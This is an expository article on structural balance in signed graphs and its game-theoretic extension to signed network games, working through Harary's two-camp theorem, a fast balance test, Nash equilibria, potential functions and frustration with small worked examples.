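# Structural balance in signed graphs and two-camp equilibria in games

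## Signed graphs, balance and the two-camp theorem

A network in which every tie is either friendly or hostile is structurally balanced when its members can be divided into two camps, with only friendly ties inside each camp and only hostile ties between them. The idea comes from the social psychology of the 1940s. Mathematicians turned it into a theorem about graphs, and researchers have since applied it to friendships, alliances between states and models of magnetic materials. Game theorists also ask whether members who each pick a side for private benefit end up in the two camps.

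Ties among four people can force a division. Ann and Ben are friends, Ben and Carla are enemies, Carla and Dev are friends, and Dev and Ann are enemies. The other two pairs have no dealings. Suppose that friends must stand on the same side of a room and enemies on opposite sides. If Ann stands on the left, Ben must join her, Carla must stand on the right, and Dev must join Carla. This also puts Dev and Ann on opposite sides, as their enmity requires. The only other arrangement that works is the same one with left and right swapped.

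If Dev and Ann become friends and the other three ties stay the same, no arrangement satisfies all four ties. The other three still put Ann on the left and Dev on the right, but friends should be on the same side.

### Signs, cycles and balance

A signed graph consists of a finite set of members, ties that each join two members, and a plus or minus sign on each tie. A plus represents friendship, alliance or agreement, and a minus represents the opposite. A path follows ties from one member to another without visiting any member twice. A cycle is a path with one more tie from its last member back to its first. The sign of a path or cycle is the product of its ties' signs, counting plus as +1 and minus as −1, so it is positive when the number of minus ties is even (including zero) and negative when it is odd.

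A signed graph is balanced when every cycle in it is positive. The first version of the four-person network has a single cycle, Ann–Ben–Carla–Dev–Ann, with sign (+1)(−1)(+1)(−1) = +1, so the network is balanced. In the second version, the cycle's sign is (+1)(−1)(+1)(+1) = −1, so the network is not balanced.

The smallest nontrivial cycle is a triangle. Three mutual friends form a positive triangle, and so do two friends with a common enemy. A triangle with exactly one hostile tie, where one person has two friends who are enemies, is negative. Three mutual enemies also form a negative triangle, because the product of three minus signs is negative.

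If every pair in the network has a tie, checking the triangles is enough to tell whether it is balanced. Any longer cycle then has a chord, a tie between two of its members that is not part of the cycle. The chord splits the cycle into two shorter ones. Its sign appears in both, so it cancels when their signs are multiplied, and the product is the sign of the original cycle. The shorter cycles can be split in the same way until only triangles remain. When ties are missing, checking the triangles may not be enough, as in the unbalanced version of the four-person network, which has no triangles.

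### From Heider's triads to graphs of any size

The theory of balance began with triangles. In *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, the psychologist Fritz Heider (1946) asked how a person's attitudes fit together. He considered a person p, another person o, and a thing, event or third person x, all as p sees them. He called a triad balanced if all three relations are positive, or if two are negative and one is positive. For example, someone who likes a friend because the friend got rid of something they both dislike is in a balanced state. Heider expected an unbalanced triad to produce forces that push the attitudes towards balance, or tension if the attitudes cannot change.

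He reached the rule for negative relations by treating liking as if it were equality. If a = b and b ≠ c, then a ≠ c, which is the triad of two friends and a common enemy. The analogy leaves one case open, because three things can all differ from one another. Heider judged the triad with three negative relations to be "too indetermined" to make a good psychological balance. His doubt marks the point where the two-camp picture needs an extra assumption. If there are only two sides to choose from, three parties cannot all be on different ones, and the all-hostile triad is impossible to satisfy. (A later and weaker definition of balance accepts that triad, and so permits more than two hostile groups.)

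Heider's scheme covered at most three entities. In 1953 the mathematician Frank Harary gave the general definition of balance in terms of cycles, along with the theorem that carries his name. He and the social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright then applied this mathematics to psychology in *Structural Balance* (Cartwright and Harary, 1956). They extended Heider's notion to any number of people and to liking that goes only one way, and argued that it applies to whole social groups as well as to one person's attitudes.

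Cartwright and Harary also distinguished disliking, which is the opposite of liking, from the mere absence of liking, which is no tie at all. Earlier writers had blurred the two. They tested the distinction on data from an experiment by Jordan, who had asked people to imagine themselves in 64 three-way situations and rate how unpleasant each one felt. Jordan had coded "has no sort of bond or relationship with" as a negative relation, and on his coding the balanced situations averaged 46 for unpleasantness and the unbalanced ones 57. Cartwright and Harary recoded such phrases as missing ties, which left many of the situations with no cycle to judge. The averages were now 39 for the balanced situations, 51 for those without a cycle, and 66 for the unbalanced ones, so the gap between balanced and unbalanced situations grew from 11 points to 27. This was a reanalysis after the fact, and Cartwright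 and Harary conceded that it was not a strict test, since the subjects may have filled in relations that Jordan left unspecified.

The mathematics is older than the psychology. Zaslavsky (2018), in *A Mathematical Bibliography of Signed and Gain Graphs and Allied Areas*, points to equivalent theorems in a section of Dénes Kőnig's 1936 textbook on graph theory. Kőnig described certain subgraphs that correspond to the hostile ties of a balanced graph, and he did not use plus and minus signs.

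### The theorem and its proof

Harary proved that a signed graph is balanced exactly when its members can be split into two camps, with every friendly tie inside a camp and every hostile tie between the camps. He also showed that balance is equivalent to all paths between any two given members having the same sign.

We first prove the harder direction, from balance to camps, assuming that the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins any two members. We pick a member r and give it the sign +1. For every other member i, we choose a path from r to i and let $\tau_i$ be the sign of that path. We then need to check that $\tau_i$ does not depend on which path we chose.

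In a balanced graph, any two paths P and Q from r to i have the same sign. Going out along P and back along Q makes a round trip whose sign is the sign of P times the sign of Q. If the round trip visits someone twice before returning to its start, it can be split at that person into two shorter round trips, and its sign is the product of theirs. Repeating this leaves only round trips that visit nobody twice before returning to their start. Each of these is either a cycle, which is positive because the graph is balanced, or a step along a single tie and back, which is positive because the tie's sign is multiplied by itself. The whole round trip is therefore positive, so P and Q have the same sign.

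Now take any tie, between i and j say, and write $s_{ij}$ for its sign. Follow a path from r to i and then cross the tie to j. This route has the sign $\tau_i s_{ij}$. The cutting argument works for routes that revisit people just as it does for paths, so the route must agree with the path that fixed $\tau_j$. Hence $\tau_j = \tau_i s_{ij}$, and multiplying both sides by $\tau_i$ gives

$$s_{ij} = \tau_i \tau_j .$$

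A friendly tie joins two members with the same value of $\tau$, and a hostile tie joins two members with opposite values. The members with +1 form one camp and those with −1 form the other. If the graph is disconnected, the same construction works in each component.

For the reverse direction, suppose the two camps exist and consider a walk around any cycle. Each hostile tie leads to the other camp, and each friendly tie stays within the same camp. Since the walk ends where it began, it switches camps an even number of times. The cycle therefore has an even number of hostile ties, so it is positive.

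Zaslavsky (2013), in *Signed Graphs and Geometry*, gives a shorter proof by switching, an operation that reverses the signs of all ties between a chosen set of members and everybody else. He remarks that Harary's original proof was much less efficient. The longer proof by paths, however, can be used as a procedure.

The theorem also explains how influence spreads through a group. Cartwright and Harary assumed that people who like each other move each other's opinions in the intended direction, while people who dislike each other move them in the opposite one. If Ann and Ben like each other but Ben and Carla dislike each other, a view that Ann urges on Ben and Ben passes on to Carla will turn Carla against it. In a balanced group, an opinion has a positive effect on members of the sender's own camp and a negative effect on members of the other camp, whatever chain of people it travels through.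 In an unbalanced group, some members receive opposite pushes from the same sender through different chains.

### A fast test

Checking balance directly from the definition means checking every cycle, which quickly becomes impractical as the group grows. Four people who all have ties with one another form 7 cycles, and ten form 556,014.

The proof avoids almost all of this work. It starts with a spanning tree, a set of ties that links everyone without forming a cycle. For n people, the tree contains n − 1 ties. One person gets +1, and signs pass outward along the tree, staying the same across a friendly tie and reversing across a hostile one. If every tie outside the tree joins equal signs when friendly and unequal signs when hostile, the graph is balanced and the signs give the two camps. If some tie fails this check, the graph is unbalanced, and that tie and the tree path between its two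 ends form a negative cycle that anyone can verify. For the ten people above, the test passes signs along 9 ties and checks the other 36. The sorting of Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev was a run of this test, with only the tie between Dev and Ann left to check.

Zaslavsky credits the method essentially to Hansen (1978) and to Harary and Kabell's *A simple algorithm to detect balance in signed graphs* (1980). The method determines only whether a signed graph is balanced. Computing the frustration index, the smallest number of ties whose removal would balance the graph, is far harder.

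### One division, possibly with an empty camp

A connected balanced graph has only one division into camps. Suppose two sign vectors $\tau$ and $\tau'$ both fit the ties. Then $\tau_i\tau_j = \tau'_i\tau'_j$ for every tie, which rearranges to $\tau_i\tau'_i = \tau_j\tau'_j$. Because the graph is connected, the product $\tau_i\tau'_i$ is the same for everybody. The two vectors are therefore either identical or opposite in every sign, and reversing every sign only swaps the names of the camps. When the graph has several disconnected pieces, the signs in each piece can be reversed independently, so the ties don't determine which camp in one piece belongs with which camp in another.

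The theorem doesn't require the members of a camp to be friends, or even to know each other. Cartwright and Harary drew balanced graphs in which neither camp is connected by ties among its own members. Suppose Ann and Ben are each enemies of both Carla and Dev, and there are no other ties. The camps are then Ann with Ben and Carla with Dev. This network has no friendly ties, and Ann and Ben are on the same side only because they have the same enemies.

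One of the camps may be empty. A connected network in which all ties are friendly satisfies the theorem with everybody in a single camp, so balance covers complete harmony as well as a split into two hostile blocs. In their review *Structural balance in complex networks*, Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) stress that balance means consistency, and that a perfectly balanced society can be perfectly polarised. Jordan's findings had already hinted that balance differs from harmony, since the subjects found negative relations unpleasant even in balanced situations.

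A third way for a network to be balanced is to have no cycles, because it then has no negative cycle, whatever its signs are. Cartwright and Harary called this "vacuous" balance. If Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Carla and there are no other ties, the network is balanced whether each tie is friendly or hostile. Finding balance in a sparse network can therefore be weak evidence that anything has pushed its members towards consistency.

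### Weights and one-way ties

Real relations vary in strength and need not be mutual, and a table of numbers can represent both features. Let $W_{ij}$ describe how member i stands towards member j. It is positive if i is friendly to j, negative if i is hostile, and zero if j does not matter to i. Its absolute value is the strength of the tie. Since $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ji}$ are separate entries, the table can show that Ann cares a great deal about Ben while Ben ignores her.

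In this setting a network is balanced if its members fall into two camps with $W_{ij} \geq 0$ whenever i and j are in the same camp and $W_{ij} \leq 0$ whenever they are in different ones. That is the definition which Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, use. In terms of the sign vector, balance means that some choice of $\tau_i = \pm 1$ makes

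$$\tau_i W_{ij} \tau_j \geq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j .$$

Vaccario and colleagues point out that positive weights cannot change the sign of a cycle, so a weighted signed network is balanced exactly when the same network without its weights is.

When ties are one-way, fewer cycles follow the arrows, and a network may fit no division into two camps even though it has no negative cycle of this kind. For example, if Ann likes Ben, Ben likes Carla and Ann dislikes Carla, with no feelings in return, no cycle follows the arrows, yet no pair of camps fits these ties. Cartwright and Harary therefore defined balance for one-way ties using semicycles, which are cycles that may run along an arrow in either direction. With this definition, the theorem and its proof still hold, because the path argument doesn't depend on direction.

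Two ties between the same two people form a semicycle of length two. If Ann likes Ben and Ben dislikes Ann, that semicycle is negative and the network is unbalanced, regardless of the other ties. In a balanced network, $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ji}$ therefore never have opposite signs, though they may differ in size and one may be zero.

Beineke and Harary (1978), in *Consistency in Marked Digraphs*, recall a result from a 1965 book by Harary, Norman and Cartwright. If every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, then checking the cycles that follow arrows is enough to test for balance. The reason is a variant of the round-trip argument. Suppose two routes follow the arrows from i to j, and a third follows them back from j to i. Each of the first two makes a positive round trip with the third, so all three have the same sign.

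### The signed game

So far nobody in the network has chosen anything. Heider's forces act on the ties, which change until they are consistent. Vanelli and colleagues hold the ties fixed and let the members choose sides. Each member is a player, and each player i picks an action $x_i$, which is either +1 or −1. The two actions can stand for two parties, two technologies, two alliances or two opinions. The payoff to player i is

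$$u_i = h_i x_i + x_i \sum_j W_{ij} x_j .$$

The first term is player i's own bias, which doesn't depend on the other players. It favours +1 if $h_i$ is positive and −1 if $h_i$ is negative. The second term adds up the player's payoffs from each tie. A friendly tie of weight 3 adds 3 when the two players make the same choice and subtracts 3 when they differ. A hostile tie of weight −3 does the reverse.

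The signed game includes two familiar families of games as special cases. In a coordination game, no weight is negative and everyone wants to match, as when people adopt a technology because their contacts use it. In an anti-coordination game, no weight is positive and everyone wants to differ, as when people compete for something that gets crowded. The signed game allows any mixture of signs, so one player may want to match another who wants to avoid them.

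A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest possible payoff given everyone else's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the others. Vanelli and colleagues consider only pure equilibria, in which players do not randomise.

With two actions there is only one alternative to compare. If player i changes from $x_i$ to $-x_i$, every term in the payoff changes sign, because $x_i$ multiplies all of them. The payoff from staying minus the payoff from changing is therefore

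$$2 x_i \Big( h_i + \sum_j W_{ij} x_j \Big).$$

Staying is a best response when this is not negative. A set of choices is thus a Nash equilibrium exactly when

$$x_i \Big( h_i + \sum_j W_{ij} x_j \Big) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every player } i .$$

The bracket is the total pull on player i, and the player's action must not go against it. If the pull is zero, the player is indifferent and either action satisfies the condition. The condition uses only the weights in player i's own row of the table. The weights that other players place on i affect i only through those players' choices.

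Suppose that Ann has a friendship of weight 3 with Ben, an enmity of weight −1 with Dev, and no bias, and that Ben and Dev both currently play +1. The pull on Ann is 3 − 1 = 2, so her best response is +1. This puts her on the same side as her enemy, because her tie to Ben is stronger than her tie to Dev. If she instead has a bias of −3, the pull is 2 − 3 = −1 and her best response is −1. She then opposes Dev, but also her friend Ben.

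In both cases Ann responds sensibly but leaves one of her ties unsatisfied, even though her network is balanced and has a division that would satisfy every tie. Harary's theorem guarantees that division from the signs alone, but the players also respond to strengths, biases and each other's choices. The theorem does not establish whether players who follow only their own payoffs will choose the two camps.

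## A fully balanced network and its equilibria

Six players form two camps, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Every pair inside a camp has a friendly tie of weight 2. Three hostile ties of weight −c, with c > 0, join 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. Each tie has the same weight in both directions, and no player has a bias. The network is balanced, so by Harary's theorem one division satisfies every tie. It is the two-camp profile τ, in which players 1, 2 and 3 choose +1 and players 4, 5 and 6 choose −1.

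Whether the players will choose that profile out of self-interest depends partly on c. Some facts hold for every balanced network, though, and they are easiest to derive by renaming the actions.

### Relabelling one camp

Suppose that the players choose by pressing buttons marked +1 and −1, and that somebody swaps the two marks for players 4, 5 and 6 only. Every combination of presses still gives the same payoffs. Player 1 used to gain by pressing a button with a different mark from player 4's, and now gains by pressing one with the same mark. Players 4 and 5 still gain from equal marks because both had their marks swapped, and players 1 and 2 still do because neither did. Every hostile tie has become friendly and every friendly tie has stayed friendly, so all six players now want to match.

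To see this in symbols, write $y_i = \tau_i x_i$ for player i's action under the new labels. Since $\tau_i$ is +1 or −1, it follows that $x_i = \tau_i y_i$, and putting this into the payoff of the signed game gives

$$u_i = (\tau_i h_i)\, y_i + y_i \sum_j (\tau_i W_{ij} \tau_j)\, y_j .$$

This is also a signed game, with weights $\tau_i W_{ij} \tau_j$ and biases $\tau_i h_i$. By the definition of balance, none of the new weights is negative, so each equals $|W_{ij}|$. Only balanced networks have a $\tau$ that makes every weight nonnegative. Vanelli and colleagues call the operation a gauge transformation, a term from physics. It is Zaslavsky's switching, applied to the actions and biases as well as the ties.

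Relabelling doesn't change any player's payoff, so a best response is still a best response. The equilibria of the game on a balanced network therefore correspond one to one with those of a matching game. The two-camp profile τ becomes the profile in which everybody plays +1, and its reverse becomes the one in which everybody plays −1.

These results do not require payoffs that add up tie by tie. In *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, Neary (2026) allows payoffs of any form and shows that relabelling actions can turn a game of strategic substitutes, where a higher action by one player makes neighbours want lower ones, into a game of strategic complements, where it makes them want higher ones, exactly when the network is bipartite. In a bipartite network, the players form two groups and all ties run between the groups, as with buyers and sellers. A network with only hostile ties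 is balanced under the same condition. Neary also proves a converse, that on any network that is not bipartite, some game of substitutes has no pure equilibrium.

### Why there is always an equilibrium

In the relabelled game, a player who moves from −1 to +1 never makes +1 less attractive to any other player. A game with this property is called supermodular, and Vanelli and colleagues show that a signed game is supermodular exactly when no weight is negative. Supermodularity guarantees an equilibrium, by an argument that Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021) use for matching games in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*.

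From any profile in the new labels, the players can reach an equilibrium in two phases. In the first, players at −1 who would gain from +1 move up, one at a time, until no such player remains. In the second, players at +1 who would gain from −1 move down, one at a time, until no such player remains. Each move down can only make −1 more attractive to the others, so no player at −1 gains a reason to move up during the second phase. When it ends, everybody is therefore playing a best response. Each player moves at most once in each phase, so six players need at most twelve moves.

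Undoing the relabelling gives Proposition 3 of Vanelli and colleagues, which is that a signed game on a balanced network has at least one equilibrium, and that from any starting profile some sequence of best responses, with one player moving at a time, leads to one. This holds for one-way ties and biases of any size.

The same procedure finds the two extreme equilibria. If everybody starts at +1 in the new labels, players can only switch to −1, and the switching stops at the equilibrium with the most players at +1. Starting everybody at −1 gives the equilibrium with the fewest. Every supermodular game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium like these, and the algorithms in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) build on this fact.

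Some sequence of moves leads to an equilibrium, but not every sequence does. Suppose Ann wants to match Ben, Ben wants to match Carla and Carla wants to match Ann, with no ties in the other directions. All ties are friendly, so the network is balanced. Ann starts at +1 and the other two at −1, and they take turns in the order Carla, Ann, Ben. Each player gains by switching at every turn, and after six moves all three are back where they started. However, this cycle continues only if the order of turns is contrived. Arditti and colleagues prove that if players take turns at random and stay put when indifferent, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1.

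With two-way ties of equal weight, no order of moves can go round in a circle. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, describe such a case as the party affiliation game, in which people choose between two parties and like to share one with their friends but not with their enemies. Their players care only whether the total pull of their ties favours their choice, and not by how much. For the signed game itself, Vanelli and colleagues give the function

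$$\Phi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} x_i x_j + \sum_i h_i x_i .$$

When one player changes its action, Φ changes by exactly the amount that this player gains or loses, so Φ is a potential function. Each time a player gains by changing its action, Φ rises. Because Φ has finitely many values, such moves must eventually stop, and they can only stop at an equilibrium. In physics, −Φ is the energy of the Ising model of magnetism.

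This argument doesn't use balance, so the six-player network would have an equilibrium whatever the signs of its ties. Balance helps establish existence when ties are one-way or unequal. In a two-way network, it affects which equilibria exist.

### When the two camps are an equilibrium

Let $w_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|$ be the total strength of player i's ties. When everybody plays τ, every tie is satisfied, so player i collects the full $w_i$ from its ties and $\tau_i h_i$ from its bias. Since changing sides reverses the sign of a player's payoff, the two-camp profile is an equilibrium exactly when

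$$w_i + \tau_i h_i \geq 0 \quad \text{for every player } i .$$

For the reverse profile, −τ, the condition is $w_i - \tau_i h_i \geq 0$. Both profiles are equilibria when no player's bias is larger, in absolute value, than the total strength of its ties. In particular, both are equilibria of every balanced network without bias, whatever the strength of the hostile ties. Other equilibria can also exist, as they do in the six-player network.

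The first case is c = 1. In the two-camp profile, each player has two satisfied friendships worth 2 each and one satisfied enmity worth 1, for a payoff of 5. The reverse profile gives the same payoff, and both are equilibria because 5 is the most a player can get. If all six players choose +1, each gets 4 from its friends and loses 1 to its enemy, for a payoff of 3. A player who switched alone would get −3, so this is also an equilibrium, as is the profile in which all six choose −1. There are no other equilibria. If the members of a camp disagreed, one of them would lose 4 by differing from both friends and gain at most 1 from its enemy, so it would do better to switch. Each camp must therefore be unanimous, which leaves only these four profiles.

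In the all-alike profiles, enemies choose the same side, although every player would do better in a two-camp profile. If players 4, 5 and 6 changed sides together, all six players' payoffs would rise from 3 to 5. If only 4 and 5 changed, their own payoffs would drop to 1, but player 6 would then gain by following, and all six would end up at 5. The all-alike profiles are still equilibria because no player gains by changing sides alone. The potential function Φ is also higher at the two-camp profiles, where it is 15, than at the all-alike ones, where it is 9. Φ cannot exceed 15 in this network because that is the combined strength of the nine ties.

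Now let c = 5. A player's one enemy matters more to it than its two friends combined, 5 against 4, so its best response is always to differ from its enemy. The equilibria are the profiles in which 1 differs from 4, 2 from 5 and 3 from 6. There are eight, because players 1, 2 and 3 can choose freely and their enemies' choices follow. Two of them are the two-camp profile and its reverse, which now give each player 9. The other six mix the camps. For example, suppose players 1, 2 and 6 choose +1 and players 3, 4 and 5 choose −1. Players 3 and 6 are then each on the opposite side from both of their friends and get 5 − 4 = 1, while the other four players get 5. If player 3 alone switched, it would rejoin its friends but be on the same side as player 6, and its payoff would fall to −1. If players 3 and 6 switched together, every player would get 9.

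The equilibria change at c = 4. Any positive c below 4 gives the same four equilibria as c = 1, and any c above 4 gives the same eight as c = 5. At c = 4 some players are indifferent, and all ten profiles from the two lists are equilibria (the lists share the two-camp profile and its reverse). Stronger hostility between the camps thus removes the equilibria in which everyone agrees and creates ones in which friends take opposite sides, even though the network stays balanced.

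Such counts can be explained using the atoms defined in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017). The paper calls a stable pattern of who adopts a behaviour a convention. A group is an atom if its members behave alike in every convention and no larger group containing it does. In the relabelled six-player game with c = 1, the groups whose members act alike in every equilibrium are the two camps. Each camp can take either action, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 equilibria. With c = 5, the groups are the three pairs of enemies, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

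### Fifteen equal ties

The mixed equilibria depend on which ties exist and how strong they are. Suppose instead that all 15 pairs have a tie of weight 1, friendly inside the camps and hostile across them. The camps and the profile τ are the same as before, and τ gives each player a payoff of 5.

After relabelling, this is a game in which each player wants to match all five others equally. Consider any profile in which the players don't all have the same label, and look at the smaller of the two groups, or at either group if they are equal. Say it has m members, where m is 1, 2 or 3. Each member matches the m − 1 others in its group and fails to match the 6 − m players outside it, so its payoff is

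$$(m - 1) - (6 - m) = 2m - 7 .$$

This is −5, −3 or −1, so every member of that group would gain by leaving it. Only a unanimous profile can be an equilibrium, and in the old labels that means τ or −τ. The profile in which all six choose +1, which was stable with c = 1, is not an equilibrium here because each player would share a side with two friends and three enemies.

The same reasoning works for any number of players with equal ties. More generally, Arditti and colleagues showed that a matching game has an equilibrium with both actions in use exactly when the players can be split into two groups so that, with bias included, no player is drawn more strongly to the other group than to their own. The two triangles are such groups when c = 1, but no such split exists when all fifteen ties are equal.

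### When a bias breaks the split

Suppose that c = 1 again and player 1 has a bias of −6. Player 1's ties have a total strength of 5, so $w_1 + \tau_1 h_1 = 5 - 6 = -1$, and the two-camp profile τ is no longer an equilibrium. Player 1 prefers −1 whatever the others do.

A bias in the other direction would have left τ an equilibrium. The effect of a bias depends on the product $\tau_i h_i$, which is positive when a player's own preference agrees with its camp's side. Romero (2026), in *Separating Field-Camp Alignment from Structural Balance in a Frustrated Random-Field Ising Model*, simulated voters with partisan leanings to test how much this agreement matters. In one version, the signs followed two camps, apart from a few random errors, and the camps matched the voters' leanings. Another version shuffled the camp labels among the voters, which kept every cycle's sign but broke the link with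 the leanings. Romero compared the spread of energies that a random search found in each version with the spread in a network whose signs were independent coin flips. The matched version differed clearly from the coin flips. With 90 voters the shuffled version did not, and with up to 300 voters it differed only slightly. Romero points out that the direction of the result was predictable from the relabelling formula. The results are also simulated energies, not the choices of real voters. Still, a nearly balanced network can behave much like a disordered one if its members' own preferences are unrelated to its camps.

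Two opposed biases can remove both polarised equilibria. If player 1 has a bias of −6 and its friend player 2 has a bias of +6, player 1 will not play its part in τ and player 2 will not play its part in −τ. Proposition 3 still guarantees that an equilibrium exists. There are two, and players 1 and 2 are on opposite sides in both.

With player 1 alone biased, the game has three equilibria, and player 1 chooses −1 in all of them. They are the reverse profile −τ, the profile in which all six players choose −1, and the profile that differs from τ only in player 1's choice. Play that starts at τ ends at the third equilibrium. Player 1 moves to −1, which raises its payoff from −1 to 1. Players 2 and 3 are now on the opposite side from player 1, their friend, but each is still with the other and opposed to an enemy, so each gets −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 and stays. Player 4 is now on the same side as its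 enemy and gets 3, players 5 and 6 still get 5, and no player gains by moving. At −τ, player 1 would get 11 and everyone else 5, so four players would be better off than at the third equilibrium and none would be worse off. Single best responses cannot take the players from the third equilibrium to −τ, because whoever moved first would lower its own payoff.

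## Three small games without balance

Every signed game on a balanced network has an equilibrium, even when ties are one-way and biases are large. Among unbalanced games, matching pennies and a one-way ring of three enemies have none, while a triangle of mutual enemies has six. No player in these three games has a bias. The difference comes from whether each tie has the same sign and strength in both directions.

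### Matching pennies

Player 1 wants to match player 2, and player 2 wants to differ from player 1. They could be a shopper who copies a fashion leader and a leader who doesn't want to look like the shopper. In the signed game $W_{12} = 1$ and $W_{21} = -1$, so the payoffs are

$$u_1 = x_1 x_2, \qquad u_2 = -x_1 x_2 .$$

In each of the four profiles, one player gets 1 and the other gets −1, and the player with −1 would get 1 by switching, so none of the four is an equilibrium. From (+1, +1), player 2 switches to differ from player 1, then player 1 switches to match player 2. After each has switched twice, they are back at (+1, +1).

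Vanelli and colleagues point out that a player can ignore the other if its bias is at least as large as its tie, which is 1 here. If player 1 has a bias of +2, it always plays +1, player 2 settles on −1, and the game has an equilibrium. If both biases are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the game still has no equilibrium.

### A one-way ring of enemies

Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. No player cares about the one trying to avoid them, so $W_{12} = W_{23} = W_{31} = -1$ and all other weights are zero. An equilibrium would need $x_1 = -x_2 = x_3 = -x_1$, which is impossible. Vanelli and colleagues use this game to show that an equilibrium can be missing even when every tie is negative.

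When two players are on one side and one is on the other, exactly one player shares a side with the player it wants to avoid. By switching, it solves its own problem and creates the same problem for whoever wants to avoid it. From (+1, +1, −1), play runs through

$$(+,+,-) \to (-,+,-) \to (-,+,+) \to (-,-,+) \to (+,-,+) \to (+,-,-) \to (+,+,-) .$$

Each mover's payoff rises from −1 to 1, and at each step only one player gains by moving, so play never leaves this loop.

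Matching pennies is a ring of the same kind with two players. At an equilibrium of any one-way ring without bias, each player's action equals the next player's action times the sign of the tie between them. When we multiply these conditions around the ring, every action appears twice and cancels, so the product of the signs must be +1. Such a ring therefore has an equilibrium exactly when it is balanced. For example, four players who each want to differ from the next can reach an equilibrium by alternating, but three or five cannot.

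### Three mutual enemies

If the hostility instead runs both ways, every tie has weight −1 in each direction. When all three players choose the same side, each gets −2 and would get 2 by switching, so the two unanimous profiles are not equilibria. In each of the other six profiles, one player stands alone and gets 2 for opposing both enemies. Each of the other two shares a side with one enemy and opposes the other, and so gets 1 − 1 = 0. Switching would put that player with the other enemy instead, and the payoff would still be 0. No player can gain by switching, so all six profiles are equilibria.

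These equilibria are weak, however, because the two players on the same side are indifferent between staying and switching. If one of them switches, it joins the player who was alone and leaves its former partner alone. The former partner's payoff rises to 2, and the payoff of the player who had been alone drops to 0. Repeated switches can take the players through the same six profiles as the one-way ring, in the same order. Each mover gained 2 in the ring but gains nothing here. If indifferent players stay put, play stops at the first of the six profiles it reaches.

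The indifference depends on the ties having equal strength. Suppose the tie between players 1 and 2 has weight −3, the tie between 2 and 3 has weight −2, and the tie between 1 and 3 has weight −1. In equilibrium, players 1 and 3 must then both oppose player 2, so the only equilibria are the two profiles with 1 and 3 on one side and 2 on the other. Both leave the weakest enmity, between 1 and 3, unsatisfied, and in both every player would lose by switching sides.

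A triangle with two friendly ties and one hostile tie is the same game as the triangle of three enemies, with different labels. If we switch player 3, which means swapping its action labels and reversing the signs of its ties, players 1 and 2 remain enemies but both become friends of player 3. The two profiles that were not equilibria, (+, +, +) and (−, −, −), become (+, +, −) and (−, −, +). In the new game, any profile is an equilibrium unless the two enemies choose the same action and their common friend chooses the other. Heider had doubts only about the triad of three enemies, but the two triads are equivalent for players choosing between two sides.

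### Why two-way ties guarantee an equilibrium

Every tie is hostile in both the ring and the triangle, so signs alone do not distinguish them. Mutual hostility does not guarantee an equilibrium either. Suppose that all three players are enemies of one another, but each has a weight of −2 towards the next player in the ring and −1 towards the previous one. The stronger tie always determines the best response, so each player does best to differ from the next player. The game therefore has no equilibrium, just like the one-way ring.

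What the triangle has is equal weights in both directions, $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$. With this symmetry, the Φ of the previous section is a potential function. To prove that it tracks each player's payoff, we collect the terms of its formula that contain $x_i$:

$$\Phi(x) = x_i \Big( h_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j (W_{ij} + W_{ji})\, x_j \Big) + R ,$$

where R does not depend on $x_i$. If the weights are symmetric, the half-sum equals $\sum_j W_{ij} x_j$ and the first term is exactly $u_i$. When player i alone changes its action, R stays the same, so Φ and $u_i$ change by the same amount. A profile where Φ is highest is therefore an equilibrium, whatever the signs of the ties.

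Matching pennies has no potential function. Four moves bring the players back to the start, and each mover gains 2, so the function would have to rise by 8 and also return to its starting value. Vanelli and colleagues prove that no potential function exists whenever $W_{ij}$ and $W_{ji}$ differ for some pair of players i and j. If i and j take turns moving up, up, down and down while everyone else stays still, their gains add up to $4(W_{ji} - W_{ij})$, and this must be zero if a potential function exists.

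Some asymmetry does not change the equilibria, though, because multiplying all of one player's weights and its bias by the same positive number leaves its best responses unchanged. For example, if Ann cares twice as much about everything as the others do, her ties are not symmetric, but the game has the same equilibria as it would if her ties were symmetric.

### Frustration

A division into two sides frustrates a tie when it separates friends or puts enemies on the same side. In an unbalanced graph, every division frustrates at least one tie, even if the division is an equilibrium. The frustration index of a signed graph is the smallest number of ties that any division frustrates. It is also the smallest number of ties whose removal leaves a balanced graph. The index is 0 for a balanced graph and 1 for either of the unbalanced triangles. When ties have weights, one can add up the weights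 of the frustrated ties instead of counting them.

The term comes from physics, where, as Vaccario and colleagues explain, a triangle of magnets that all prefer to point opposite ways has the same trouble. The link to the potential function is direct. Without bias, each satisfied tie adds its strength to Φ and each frustrated tie subtracts its strength, so

$$\Phi(x) = (\text{strength of all ties}) - 2 \times (\text{strength of frustrated ties}) .$$

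For the triangle of enemies, Φ is 3 − 2 = 1 at the six equilibria and 3 − 6 = −3 when all three players agree. A profile with the least frustration has the highest Φ and is therefore an equilibrium.

An equilibrium need not minimize frustration, because it only has to survive changes by one player at a time. In the balanced six-player network with hostile ties of weight −5, the mixed equilibria frustrate four friendly ties even though the frustration index is 0. Without bias, no player's frustrated ties can outweigh its satisfied ones at an equilibrium, or the player would switch. Summing over all players shows that at most half of the total tie strength is frustrated.

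Large groups of mutual enemies come close to that limit. Among 100 people who are all enemies with equal strength, the best division is 50 against 50, which satisfies 2,500 ties and frustrates the other 2,450.

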